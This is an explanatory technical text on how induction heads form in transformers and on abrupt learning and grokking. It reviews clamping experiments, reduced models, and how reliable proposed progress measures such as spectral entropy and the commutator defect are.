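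Suppose the text so far is A B C A, where each letter is a token. Since B followed A last time, B is a reasonable prediction for the next token. An induction circuit makes this prediction using two attention heads in different layers.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the token just before it. The second position now holds B together with a copy of A.
2. In the second layer, the query at the last position is A, and it matches the copy of A at the second position. The head puts its weight there and copies B to the last position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

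An induction head is the second of two attention heads that together continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the two heads predict B when A appears again. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text. One ordinary attention layer is not enough, because nothing at B's position connects it with A until the first head has copied information about A there.

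### Three changes in the same stretch of training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. They also measured how much a model gains from context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th.

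In models with more than one layer, the gain from context was below 0.15 early in training, then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. Most of the rise came between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or between 1 and 3 billion in the smallest models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss briefly fell faster, which produced a small bump in the loss curve. The ordinary one-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little gain from context.

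The models' mistakes also changed as expected if they were copying earlier text. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, they became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after the name had occurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

Olsson and colleagues found that removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain from context. This held from the start of the window to the end of training. They did not remove the heads from the large models, where the evidence is mostly that the changes coincide. They suggest the changes may also coincide because the models are learning at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time.

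Later studies of language-model training make this plausible. According to Barez and colleagues, heads that follow the grammar of a sentence can specialize in the same window as induction heads. Some induction heads later turn into heads that represent which task the examples in the context illustrate, and these become responsible for most of the model's ability to learn from examples. The gain from context can thus stay at 0.4 for the rest of training while the mechanism behind it changes.

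### Moving the jump by changing the architecture

Olsson and colleagues then made induction heads easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position $j$ with the one before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is trainable, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. The mixed key at B contains some of the preceding A, so the head no longer depends on an earlier layer to put it there. One-layer models with this change developed induction heads and the gain from context, both of which they otherwise lacked. Two-layer models with this change went through the jump earlier than ordinary two-layer models trained the same way.

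This is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because Olsson and colleagues changed one thing and both the heads and the gain changed with it. It implies that the need to learn the previous-token step was delaying the jump. However, mixed keys could also help other circuits that depend on the previous token, and the result does not show how suddenly a network learns that step when the architecture does not provide it.

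In the small models, the learning rate increased during the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the jump came between 1 and 3 billion. This matters for the question of bifurcations because the learning rate, a control parameter, was still changing when the jump began. The smeared-key models and their ordinary counterparts shared the same schedule, so it cannot explain why one jump came before the other, but it could have affected how abrupt both were.

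### Checkpoint spacing and the time axis

Olsson and colleagues saved copies of their small models, called checkpoints, every 50 training steps, or about every 50 million tokens. This gives around 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens, which is enough to see the shape of the change.

For the large models, Olsson and colleagues used about 15 checkpoints, each at twice as many steps as the one before. In four of the six large models, checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is inside the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. A head that strengthened steadily over two billion tokens and one that formed within a few million could produce the same three measurements. They say that two changes occurring together is weaker evidence with so few checkpoints.

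The length of the run and the choice of axis also affect how abrupt a jump looks. The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, so their window takes up a fifth of the run. For the large models, the window would take up only 2% of the width of a plot with a linear axis up to step 131,072 (about 137 billion tokens). On a logarithmic axis starting at step 32, it would take up 8%. The logarithmic axis therefore makes this early jump look more gradual, though it doesn't do the same for the late jumps of grokking.

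Closely spaced checkpoints show which quantity changed first, and deleting parts of the network at each checkpoint shows which ones it depended on at that point. Neither method shows whether a part that formed early was necessary for later ones to form, because in an undisturbed run the early part is always present while the later ones develop.

### An induction circuit trained on a laptop

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how the circuit forms in a network small enough to train in seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Between input and output, the network had only two layers of eight attention heads each, plus normalization. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The network had to give that character's label.

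The task used 50 classes of characters, with one image each, and five possible labels. The labels were reassigned at random for every input, so the network could not memorize which label belonged to which character. It had to find the matching image in the context and copy the label that followed it.

Random guessing among the five labels gives 20% accuracy. The network soon reached 50% and stayed there for a long time, because it had learned to choose one of the two labels in the context but not to tell which was correct. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99%. The network also did well on characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training. The learning rate was constant, so no scheduled change in the training rule can have caused the drop.

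To follow individual heads, Singh and colleagues measured their induction strength:

$$\text{induction strength} = \text{weight on the correct label} - \text{weight on the incorrect label}.$$

The head assigns both weights from the position of the final image. Its strength is 0.7 if it puts 80% of its weight on the correct label and 10% on the other, and 0 if it weights the two labels equally. The strengths rose when the loss dropped, so this measure does not signal the drop far in advance.

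### Why adding up heads does not explain the jump

All eight heads in the second layer ended up with some induction strength. Singh and colleagues found that removing the strongest head from the finished network lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while removing any other single head hardly changed it. When they kept only the strongest of the eight, accuracy was 98%, about the same as with only the other seven. The heads' contributions add up, and the network has more heads than it needs.

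This redundancy makes the usual deletion test misleading. A researcher who removed the heads one at a time would conclude that seven of the eight do nothing, although several of them perform well alone.

Singh and colleagues also trained the network from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout. Each of the eight heads reached nearly perfect accuracy on its own, but the jump came later than in the full network. The head that learned fastest alone was the first to emerge when all eight trained together. The order of the other heads differed between the two settings, so the heads affect one another during training.

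Barez and colleagues explain the jump in this experiment as the sum of many heads that develop gradually. The single-head runs count against this, because each still has a plateau and a sudden drop. A sum of gradual curves is also gradual. Extra heads make the jump come sooner, but its abruptness must come from something within the circuit that each head belongs to.

### Clamping parts of the circuit

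Singh and colleagues looked for that source by clamping, or fixing chosen activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) at ideal values throughout training. They compare clamping to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control selected neurons. If a clamped network learns without a plateau, the plateau must have depended on the parts they supplied.

They divided the circuit's work into five steps:

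1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token into the current position.
3. The second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the stored information.
4. It matches the query to the correct key.
5. It copies the value to the output.

Transplanting trained weights was a poor way to supply a step. Training was much faster when the transplanted first layer came from a network with the same starting weights than when it came from one with different starting weights. Networks can store the same information in different directions, and a second layer does not automatically read from the right ones. Singh and colleagues therefore fixed the activations. For example, to supply the whole matching operation, they made the second-layer head attend only to the correct label, so the network only had to learn how to turn that label into an answer.

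The experiments used a network with one active second-layer head, the one that learned fastest. The table shows how the loss fell in each case. "3qk" stands for reading the query and key, and "3v" for reading the value.

| Steps supplied | Steps left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 5 | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | 2 to 5 | Similar plateau and drop |
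| 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | Drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| 3v, 5 | 1, 2, 3qk, 4 | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 3v, 5 | 3qk, 4 | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| 1, 2, 3qk, 4 | 3v, 5 | Smooth exponential decline |

From these runs, Singh and colleagues grouped the steps into three subcircuits. Subcircuit A consists of the first-layer steps (1 and 2), subcircuit B does the matching (3qk and 4), and subcircuit C copies the label to the output (3v and 5). The clamped runs show that copying matters, because the plateau is much shorter when the network doesn't have to learn it. Earlier explanations had concentrated on subcircuits A and B and treated copying as easy.

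The second set of experiments tests this division on new data. With more classes of characters, the jump came later, and subcircuit B, trained alone, also took longer, while subcircuit C did not. With more labels, the jump also came later, but C took longer and B did not. This makes sense because more characters require more precise matching and more labels require more precise copying. The two delays would be hard to distinguish by looking only at the whole network.

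This division is not exact, however. Three of the eight first-layer heads attend to the previous token. When Singh and colleagues removed the other five from the trained network but kept the second layer's attention unchanged, accuracy fell to 34%. Those five heads must therefore contribute to what the second layer copies, although copying belongs to subcircuit C. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, probably for the same reason.

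### What multiplying the parts does

Singh and colleagues use a simple model to explain why parts that are easy to learn alone have a plateau when they train together. In its simplest version, the network's output is the product of three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the target is 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, and gradient descent with small steps gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc),$$

with matching equations for $b$ and $c$. Apart from the factor $1-abc$, which stops the growth at the target, the relevant weights in the parity network with three blocks follow the same rule. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, this becomes $da/dt = 1-a$, and $a$ approaches its target fastest at the start. If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.01, then $a$ starts out 10,000 times more slowly. In the language of equilibria, the starting point is close to a saddle.

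The next table gives the times that follow from these equations when every part still to be learned starts at 0.01 and the others are fixed at 1.

| Parts to learn | Time until the product reaches 10% | Further time until it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Two | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Three | 98 | 2.0 |

The climb takes about the same time in all three cases. Adding parts mainly lengthens the plateau before the climb, as tightening the tolerance did in the linear models.

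The long plateau arises because each part's rate of learning depends on the size of the others. Multiplying three gradual curves does little on its own to produce a jump. If each part approached 1 at a rate equal to its remaining distance, regardless of the others, the product would reach 10% at time 0.6 and 90% at time 3.4. That climb is slower than a single part's and has hardly any plateau.

This dependence also changes the curves of the parts. When all three numbers are trained together from 0.01, each reaches only 0.02 after 50 units of time, 0.1 after 90 and 0.46 after 98, then gets close to 1 soon after. All three grow throughout the plateau, but each one's curve also has a plateau and a jump.

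Singh and colleagues found the same in the real network. They replaced the attention at each checkpoint of an ordinary run with an ideal pattern and measured the remaining loss, which tracks how good the other parts have become in normal training. The curve for copying fell sooner than the curve for a larger group of steps, but both dropped suddenly. Under clamping, copying alone had a smooth curve.

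The claim that three smoothly changing parts produce the jump therefore needs qualifying. The network learns copying smoothly when it is given everything else, and it learns matching almost as smoothly. Singh and colleagues never trained subcircuit A alone with the other two supplied, so its smoothness is inferred from the simple model. In an ordinary run, the parts they measured change about as abruptly as the behavior does. Their experiments are good evidence that the parts delay one another, but they do not reveal a quantity that rises steadily during the plateau, as the excluded loss does in modular addition.

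### Nested steps in a reduced model

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reached a similar explanation from fewer equations. The task was again to label an item, this time using eight labeled examples and 32 possible labels. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier.

Accuracy rose slowly at first and then jumped. Reddy tracked four progress measures in six runs. Two changed during the slow phase, as the network learned to answer with one of the labels in the context and the final item put more of its attention on labels in general. Picking a label at random from the context raises accuracy from about 3% (1 in 32) to about 12% (1 in 8). The other two, attention to the previous token in the first layer and attention to the correct label in the second, changed only at the jump.

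Attention to labels rose gradually before the jump, but the jump did not depend on it. To test whether this early attention helps the induction head form, Reddy replaced the two attention layers with three adjustable numbers and kept the classifier. The first number sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, the second how strongly the second layer responds to a match, and the third how strongly the second layer attends to labels of any kind. This reduced model reproduced the jump. The jump still occurred in the same way when Reddy fixed the third number at zero, which prevents the second layer from attending to labels in general.

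The two remaining numbers act through nested exponentials. Let $\beta$ be the preference for the previous token and $\alpha$ the strength of matching. For a label in 16th place, the share $q$ of first-layer attention that goes to the item just before it is

$$q = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+15}.$$

If we ignore partial matches elsewhere, the share of second-layer attention that goes to the correct label is about

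$$\frac{e^{\alpha q}}{e^{\alpha q}+16}.$$

With $\alpha=8$, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 2 and then to 4 increases $q$ from 6% to 33% and then to 78%. Attention to the correct label rises from 9% to 47% and then to 97%. The exponent contains the product of $\alpha$ and $q$, so changing one has little effect while the other is small. The product of three numbers has the same mutual dependence.

Reddy attributes the sudden formation of the head to three nested quantities of this kind, which the network learns one after another. The nesting creates cliffs in the loss landscape, and the loss falls quickly once training reaches one.

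### The order in which the parts form

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the sequence mathematically for a simplified two-layer transformer trained to label an item from $N$ labeled examples. They proved that if all weights start at zero and each step uses the exact average gradient, training can change only 19 independent combinations of the weights, however large the network is. In their experiments, only three of these became large: one for attending to the previous token, one for matching and one for the output. When they allowed only these three to change, the loss followed almost the same course and fell slightly sooner.

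The three parts form in the opposite order to the one in which the finished circuit uses them.

The output part is learned first. Even untrained attention passes on an average of everything in the context, and the correct label makes up about $1/N$ of that average. Passing this average to the output lowers the loss slightly, so the output part has a gradient from the start. It reaches half strength after a time proportional to $N$.

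The network learns matching next. The untrained first layer copies only a small share of each item, again about $1/N$, into the label that follows it. The gradient for matching is therefore about $1/N^2$, and learning it takes time proportional to $N^2$. Once matching works, attention to the previous token has a strong gradient and forms quickly.

When the context is long, doubling the number of examples in it makes the circuit take about four times as long to form, which Muşat and colleagues confirmed in simulations. The proof of the order and timing assumes that only the three parts can learn and that the inputs are at right angles to one another, but the order agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that copying develops before the rest of the circuit. The proof also explains how a network can leave the plateau from weights of exactly zero, where the product of three numbers would stay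 forever. The average over the context gives the first part something to learn from while the other two are still absent.

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) reports abrupt in-context learning in a one-layer transformer trained on a classification task, so a jump of this kind does not require two layers. Even one attention layer has to learn both where to attend and what to pass on, and it multiplies the two.

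### Several jumps in one run

In the tasks so far, the network could copy the answer from the context. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studied a setting where the answer might not be there. It used three tasks that assigned labels differently to the same 64 classes of items. The network received four labeled examples from one task, then an item whose class might not be among them. It had to infer the task from the examples and give the label that task assigned to the item.

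Accuracy rose in three jumps, with plateaus at 30 to 40%, at about 75% and at 100%. A different circuit was active on each plateau:

- On the first plateau, both layers attended only to the final item. Without the context, the network could do little better than choose among the three tasks' labels for that item.
- On the second, the first layer also attended to the labels in the context, but not to which item each one belonged to.
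- On the third, the first layer joined each item to its label, as a previous-token head does, and the second layer used these pairs to answer.

The second circuit helps because labels alone rule out some answers. Minegishi and colleagues analyzed a version with two tasks, in which each of $K$ classes has its own label and no class appears twice in an input. The final item then has two candidate labels, one from each task. If one of them appears in the context, it belongs to another item and must be wrong. This happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the network has to guess between the two, so the expected accuracy is

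$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}.$$

With nine classes, that would be 75%. The measured accuracies closely followed the theory for different numbers of classes. This kind of plateau is the accuracy an incomplete but useful method can reach, just as choosing between two labels at random gives 50%.

The attention measures in this study changed abruptly at the same times as accuracy. When Minegishi and colleagues gave the network several heads per layer, the attention measures still changed abruptly, but the jumps in accuracy became much less visible because different heads could develop different circuits in parallel. This is the reverse of grokking on modular addition, because here gradual improvement in behavior hides abrupt changes inside the network. The result also suggests that a smooth loss curve in a large language model is weak evidence that its circuits form smoothly.

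Whether a change is abrupt can also depend on the training data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can learn to recognize the $K$ chains and recall their probabilities, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains. Either method can use only how often each state occurs, or use which states follow which.

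With few chains, the network memorized them and moved gradually from the first kind of information to the second. With many chains, it first predicted from the frequencies of single states, then switched abruptly to an induction head that counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. During this switch, the first layer's attention to the previous state rose sharply, and the number of positions the layer attended to collapsed. The internal measures therefore changed about as suddenly as the behavior.

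The number of chains is fixed before training, so it is a control parameter, and the outcome changes when it passes a critical value. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a race between circuits. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but below the critical value the memorizing circuit forms first. Somewhat above this value, the network first learns the general method and later switches to memorization. The general method seems to last indefinitely only above a second, higher value. As the number of chains approaches this second value from below, the time before the switch grows roughly as the inverse square of the remaining distance.

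## Do progress measures track a cause or a pattern found afterwards?

One measure of a network can change gradually while another changes abruptly. In modular addition, the excluded loss rose steadily during the plateau, while the Gini coefficient rose sharply with the jump. In several induction-head experiments, the internal measures changed as abruptly as the behavior. Researchers can compute a vast number of quantities from a network with 200,000 weights, and many of them change slowly because training moves the weights in small steps. A progress measure may therefore be one of many such quantities, which researchers picked because its curve was smooth and reached the expected final value.

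### How looking backwards creates progress

The danger is greatest when the measure comes from the finished network. Suppose that training only pushed the weights around at random. One could still take the total change in the weights at the end of the run and ask how closely the change so far points in the same direction, using the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles). With many weights, the similarity after a share $s$ of the run is about

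$$\sqrt{s}.$$

The measure would be 0.32 after 10% of the run, 0.5 after 25% and 0.71 after half. It would climb smoothly toward 1 in every run, even though the network learned nothing.

Excluded loss is less exposed to this problem. The five frequencies come from the finished network, but deleting the waves at those frequencies tests what the network's answers depend on at each earlier point in training. If removing the waves ruins the answers at epoch 5,000, the network was using them then, however the researchers learned which waves to remove. The test doesn't show whether the growth of the waves determined when the jump came, because the squared weights and many quantities that nobody plotted were falling over the same epochs.

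Golechha, in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, found grokking in networks whose weights were outside the expected range of sizes. This is evidence against the view, held by many researchers, that the size of the weights is the main cause of grokking. Golechha proposed three other progress measures, including the sparsity of the network's activity.

### The critique in *Beyond Progress Measures*

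Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that existing progress measures lack a proof of necessity. Once a network has fitted its training examples, weight decay largely determines how its weights change. The measures describe properties the weights have after weight decay has made them small, but nobody has proved that small weights require those properties. A measure could therefore show the same apparent progress if it tracked only a by-product of the shrinking.

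Their own theory says that weight decay spaces the embeddings evenly, and that this even spacing produces generalization if the training examples cover the table well enough. They measure it by the average distance between the embeddings $\phi$ of consecutive numbers, which they call the main embedding difference:

$$\text{MED} = \frac1p \sum_{i=0}^{p-1} \lVert \phi(i+1)-\phi(i) \rVert.$$

Here $p$ is the modulus, and $\phi(p)$ means $\phi(0)$. In networks trained at moduli 47, 97, 211 and 379, this number fell at the same time as the test loss, so it gives no advance warning. In deeper transformers, it kept falling while test accuracy fluctuated.

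The new measure is open to the same objection. Weight decay can reduce the distances by shrinking every embedding, whether or not the spacing becomes more even. In a network that used the five frequencies from Nanda and colleagues' main run with equal strength, the embeddings of consecutive numbers would be about 1.67 times an embedding's length apart, compared with about 1.41 times for unrelated random embeddings. Neighbors would therefore move apart relative to their size as such a network formed, so the measure could fall only if the embeddings shrank.

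Gu and colleagues also formally define a progress measure as any function of the weights and the step number whose value can be used to determine whether the jump has occurred. This definition is too weak to exclude patterns found afterwards, because it doesn't require the measure to change gradually, change before the jump, or play any causal role. For example, test accuracy satisfies the definition, and so does the step number in a single run.

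At modulus 97, networks that Gu and colleagues trained on a random 30% of the table reached 100% test accuracy. When the team kept a block of 61 by 61 pairs out of the training set and trained on 30% of the rest, accuracy never exceeded about 57%. Part of this drop may come from having less data, since training used only about 18% of the table, but it also matters which sums are missing, and no measure of the embeddings alone can take that into account.

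### Theory stated in advance

One reply to the objection is to derive the measure from theory before looking at a trained network. Of the three main cases, only sparse parity had a theory that allowed this from the start. In the network that Barak and colleagues designed for their proof, the equations show which weights must grow, and accuracy depends on nothing else that changes, so researchers did not have to search for a measure that rose smoothly.

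The reply is weaker for the ordinary networks in their experiments. Nanda and colleagues describe the parity measure as heuristic, in contrast to the proof that training amplifies the mechanism. The largest weight change is a rough detector of that amplification, and other detectors were possible. But the theory also predicted that without progress the measure would grow with the square root of time, and a departure from that curve is better evidence than smooth growth alone. In the other two cases, the theories came after the reverse engineering, so they explain a pattern that researchers already knew.

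### Measures that need no knowledge of the circuit

Another reply is to use measures that don't require knowledge of the circuit. Researchers can't tailor these to the finished solution, although they can still try many and report the ones that look good.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured synergy, the information that neurons carry together but not separately. They used a quantity called O-information. For $n$ variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, together called $Z$, it is

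$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j})\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy (uncertainty measured in bits) and $Z_{-j}$ means all the variables except $Z_j$. Two random bits and their parity give $\Omega=-1$, because any two of the three look unrelated but together determine the third. Three copies of one bit give $\Omega=+1$. Negative values indicate synergy, positive ones redundancy.

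Clauw and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 97, five for each setting, and grouped the 250 hidden neurons into ten clusters. Networks that later grokked had an early peak in synergy, and those with so much weight decay that they never grokked had lower synergy. They do not report how many training steps before grokking this peak came. With low weight decay, synergy peaked, fell and rose again before the network generalized, so the early peak did not show that the jump was near. They call the findings preliminary and say that more models and statistical tests are needed.

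*Spectral entropy* measures how many directions a network's internal activity spreads over. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* takes the activity just before the output layer and computes the share $p_k$ of its variation along each of $d$ principal directions. The normalized entropy is

$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln d}.$$

The measure is 1 if all directions are equally strong and 0 if a single direction has all the variation. With 128 directions, the starting value of about 0.78 corresponds to an even spread over 44 of them. The proposed threshold for grokking, 0.609, corresponds to an even spread over 19.

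In ten runs on addition modulo 97, entropy dropped rapidly an average of 1,020 steps before grokking, which occurred around step 14,360. The entropy threshold of 0.609, which networks supposedly reach before they generalize, is less reliable than this lead time. It is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, so a run may be above or below it when it groks. In five further runs, entropy at that moment ranged from 0.555 to 0.654, and three of the networks generalized while still above the threshold.

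The entropy also predicts how much training remains. A curve fitted to its distance from the threshold explained 54% of the variation in the remaining time, and in a comparison of seven predictors, the size of the weights explained only about 7%. However, the comparison did not include the number of steps already taken. Since the entropy falls steadily during training, its predictions may partly reflect that number. A better test would check whether entropy differs between fast and slow runs at the same step. The reported forecast error of about 4% is for predictions made just before the jump, when there is little remaining time to predict.

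Entropy can also collapse without generalization. In a network without attention, trained at modulus 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Concentrated activity helps the network generalize only if it lies in directions that suit the task.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) track a different property. They separate the final output layer from the earlier layers and measure the earlier layers by their critical dimension. To compute it, they project the network's internal activity onto random dimensions and find the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower number means the classes are easier to tell apart. The computation requires the correct labels but no knowledge of how the network solves the task.

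On modular addition, permutations and parity, roughly 20 to 80% of the critical dimension's total fall on training examples, and 5 to 50% on test examples, happened before test accuracy started to rise. The results are reported as shares of the fall instead of a lead time in steps. At 5%, hardly any of the improvement was hidden.

The measure can also provide evidence against hidden progress, which is a point in its favor. In an earlier example of grokking on handwritten digits, researchers had multiplied the starting weights by more than four and trained on only 1,000 of 60,000 images. Chou and colleagues found that the critical dimension rose before the jump and that a newly fitted output layer did worse over time, so the internal representation was deteriorating. Both the deterioration and the delay disappeared with ordinary starting weights and the full dataset.

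### A warning signal with a mixed record

The *commutator defect* has the longest lead times, but they are hard to use. It measures how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. Take one step on batch A and then one on batch B, go back, and take the steps in the opposite order. If the resulting weights are $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$, the defect is

$$\mathcal D = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert \eta g_B\rVert},$$

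where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two batches' gradients at the starting point. The order makes no difference if the gradients stay the same as the weights move, so a large defect indicates a strongly curved loss landscape. The onset is the first moment at which the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level.

Xu tested this signal on SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Twelve of 13 runs grokked. In 11 of those, the signal had a detectable onset 800 to 112,000 steps before the jump. The twelfth had no detectable onset, so crossing this threshold is not necessary for grokking.

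A signal that always precedes the jump may still be a poor predictor of when the jump will happen. In two runs with the same learning rate, the signal's onset came at step 1,500, but one network grokked 2,500 steps later and the other 14,500 steps later. Xu fits a power law between lead time and grokking time that explains 99% of the variation on SCAN, but much of this agreement arises because lead time is calculated as grokking time minus onset time. Every onset came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000, so differences in lead time mostly reflect differences in grokking time.

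The companion study, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, also casts doubt on the signal as a forecast. On four arithmetic operations that networks learned to generalize, the defect's onset came before the jump in all 12 runs, by 1,117 steps on average. But on two operations that they never generalized, the defect still grew to 30 to 50 times its early level. It eventually grew at least 500-fold in the runs that grokked, so the two groups are easy to tell apart afterwards, but their curves overlapped early in training, when a forecast would have been useful.

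The timing of other geometric signals relative to the jump varied by task. On modular arithmetic and on a task of tracking nested parentheses, the movement of the weights became less concentrated in one direction before the network generalized. On SCAN, it kept becoming more concentrated during and after the jump. One component of the attention weights came to dominate before the jump in modular arithmetic but only after it on the other two tasks. Studying modular arithmetic alone would have suggested that both changes precede grokking. The defect's timing was more consistent, but the evidence comes from small transformers on synthetic tasks.

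### Changing the measured quantity

Intervention is a more direct way to answer the objection. If a quantity causes the jump, changing it during the plateau should change when the jump comes. Clamping experiments have tested this for parts of the induction circuit, and Gopalani and Hu tested it for the attention in a one-layer transformer.

The transformer had to copy the first of its 16 input numbers and add neighboring numbers modulo 17. Every training batch was new, the learning rate was constant, and there was no weight decay, so memorization and cleanup played no part. Similar plateaus appeared on other tasks, including multi-digit addition, running totals and permutations.

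During the plateau, the network solved only the easy part of the task, copying the first number. Within about 50 steps, it also began to repeat itself, and about 80% of its outputs matched the next one. Its internal representations of different positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but attention to the right positions increased, and the repetition and similarity began to decrease. The task's definition determines which positions are right, so this progress measure did not require a fully trained network.

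Strengthening the attention at those positions shortened the plateau, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Boosting the attention tenfold from the first training step also lowered the peak similarity to about 0.6. When Gopalani and Hu started the boost at step 25, 50 or 75 instead, the similarity dropped immediately.

Multiplying attention improves where the network attends, but it also scales up the signal from those positions, which strengthens the gradients in later layers. The transplant experiment helps separate these effects because it supplied a correct attention pattern at its normal size. The plateau nearly disappeared even when Gopalani and Hu fixed only the embeddings and the weights that determine where to attend. The similarity then peaked at about 0.45, compared with about 0.15 when they also fixed the weights that determine what to pass on. Together, these experiments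 are good evidence that slow learning of attention prolongs this plateau, but they do not explain why attention is slow to learn.

Large language models have similar symptoms early in training. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 science questions to early versions of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The average similarity between the representations of successive output tokens was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were a single token repeated. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu did not alter attention in these models, so it is unknown whether attention causes the same symptoms there.

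The interventions on spectral entropy are harder to interpret. To keep the entropy from collapsing, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's activity into each example's activity before the output layer. Grokking came 5,020 steps later on average. When they also rescaled the weights to match their size in ordinary runs, it came 8,304 steps later, and 28 of 30 networks grokked. So a difference in weight size does not explain the delay.

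But mixing does not change entropy directly. If the two examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the variation in every direction by the same factor, $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, so the shares $p_k$ and the entropy stay the same. Any change in entropy must come from how the network learns under mixing, and mixing could delay grokking for other reasons. The paper lists changes in the gradients as a possible confounder. It also reports that mixing kept the entropy above the threshold, yet all ten networks in the first experiment eventually grokked. Taken at face value, this means they did not need to cross the threshold to grok.

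The effect of intervening on the commutator defect depends on the task. On modular arithmetic, pushing the weights in directions that increase the defect did not make grokking happen earlier at any of four strengths. On nested parentheses, a single push moved grokking from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, repeated mild noise led to grokking at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in three ordinary runs, but one large push kept the model from grokking before training ended.

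The evidence that grokking requires movement in particular directions is also incomplete. In the modular-arithmetic experiments, networks never grokked when training kept only the part of the gradient along the 16 directions in which the weights had moved most in an earlier run. Keeping 16 random directions also prevented grokking, because either restriction leaves the network's roughly 290,000 weights very little room to move.

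Shrinking the gradient outside the chosen directions by 75%, instead of removing it, delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps. Doing the same with random directions delayed it by fewer than 50. This random control is weaker than it looks because it was close to ordinary training. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so nearly all of it shrinks by the same factor. The optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels that change because it divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients.

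### Training as jumps between hidden states

All these measures assume that something hidden changes gradually. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, instead describe training as jumps between a few hidden states. They fitted hidden Markov models, which assume that each state produces measurements scattered around its own averages and that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one.

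Hu and colleagues measured 14 general statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, none of which referred to a circuit. They repeated Nanda and colleagues' modular addition experiment with 40 random seeds. All the runs started in the same state and ended in another state with a low loss, but some went there directly while others passed through one or two states in between. The direct route was the fastest. On that route, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 or 2.08 on the first step of the slower routes. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs succeed without visiting it and runs that spend longer in it take longer to learn.

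This description captures differences between runs that an average curve would hide. It is not evidence that the underlying change is discrete, because Hu and colleagues chose discrete states in advance, citing earlier reports of distinct stages in learning. They selected the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters, but they compared discrete models only with one another.

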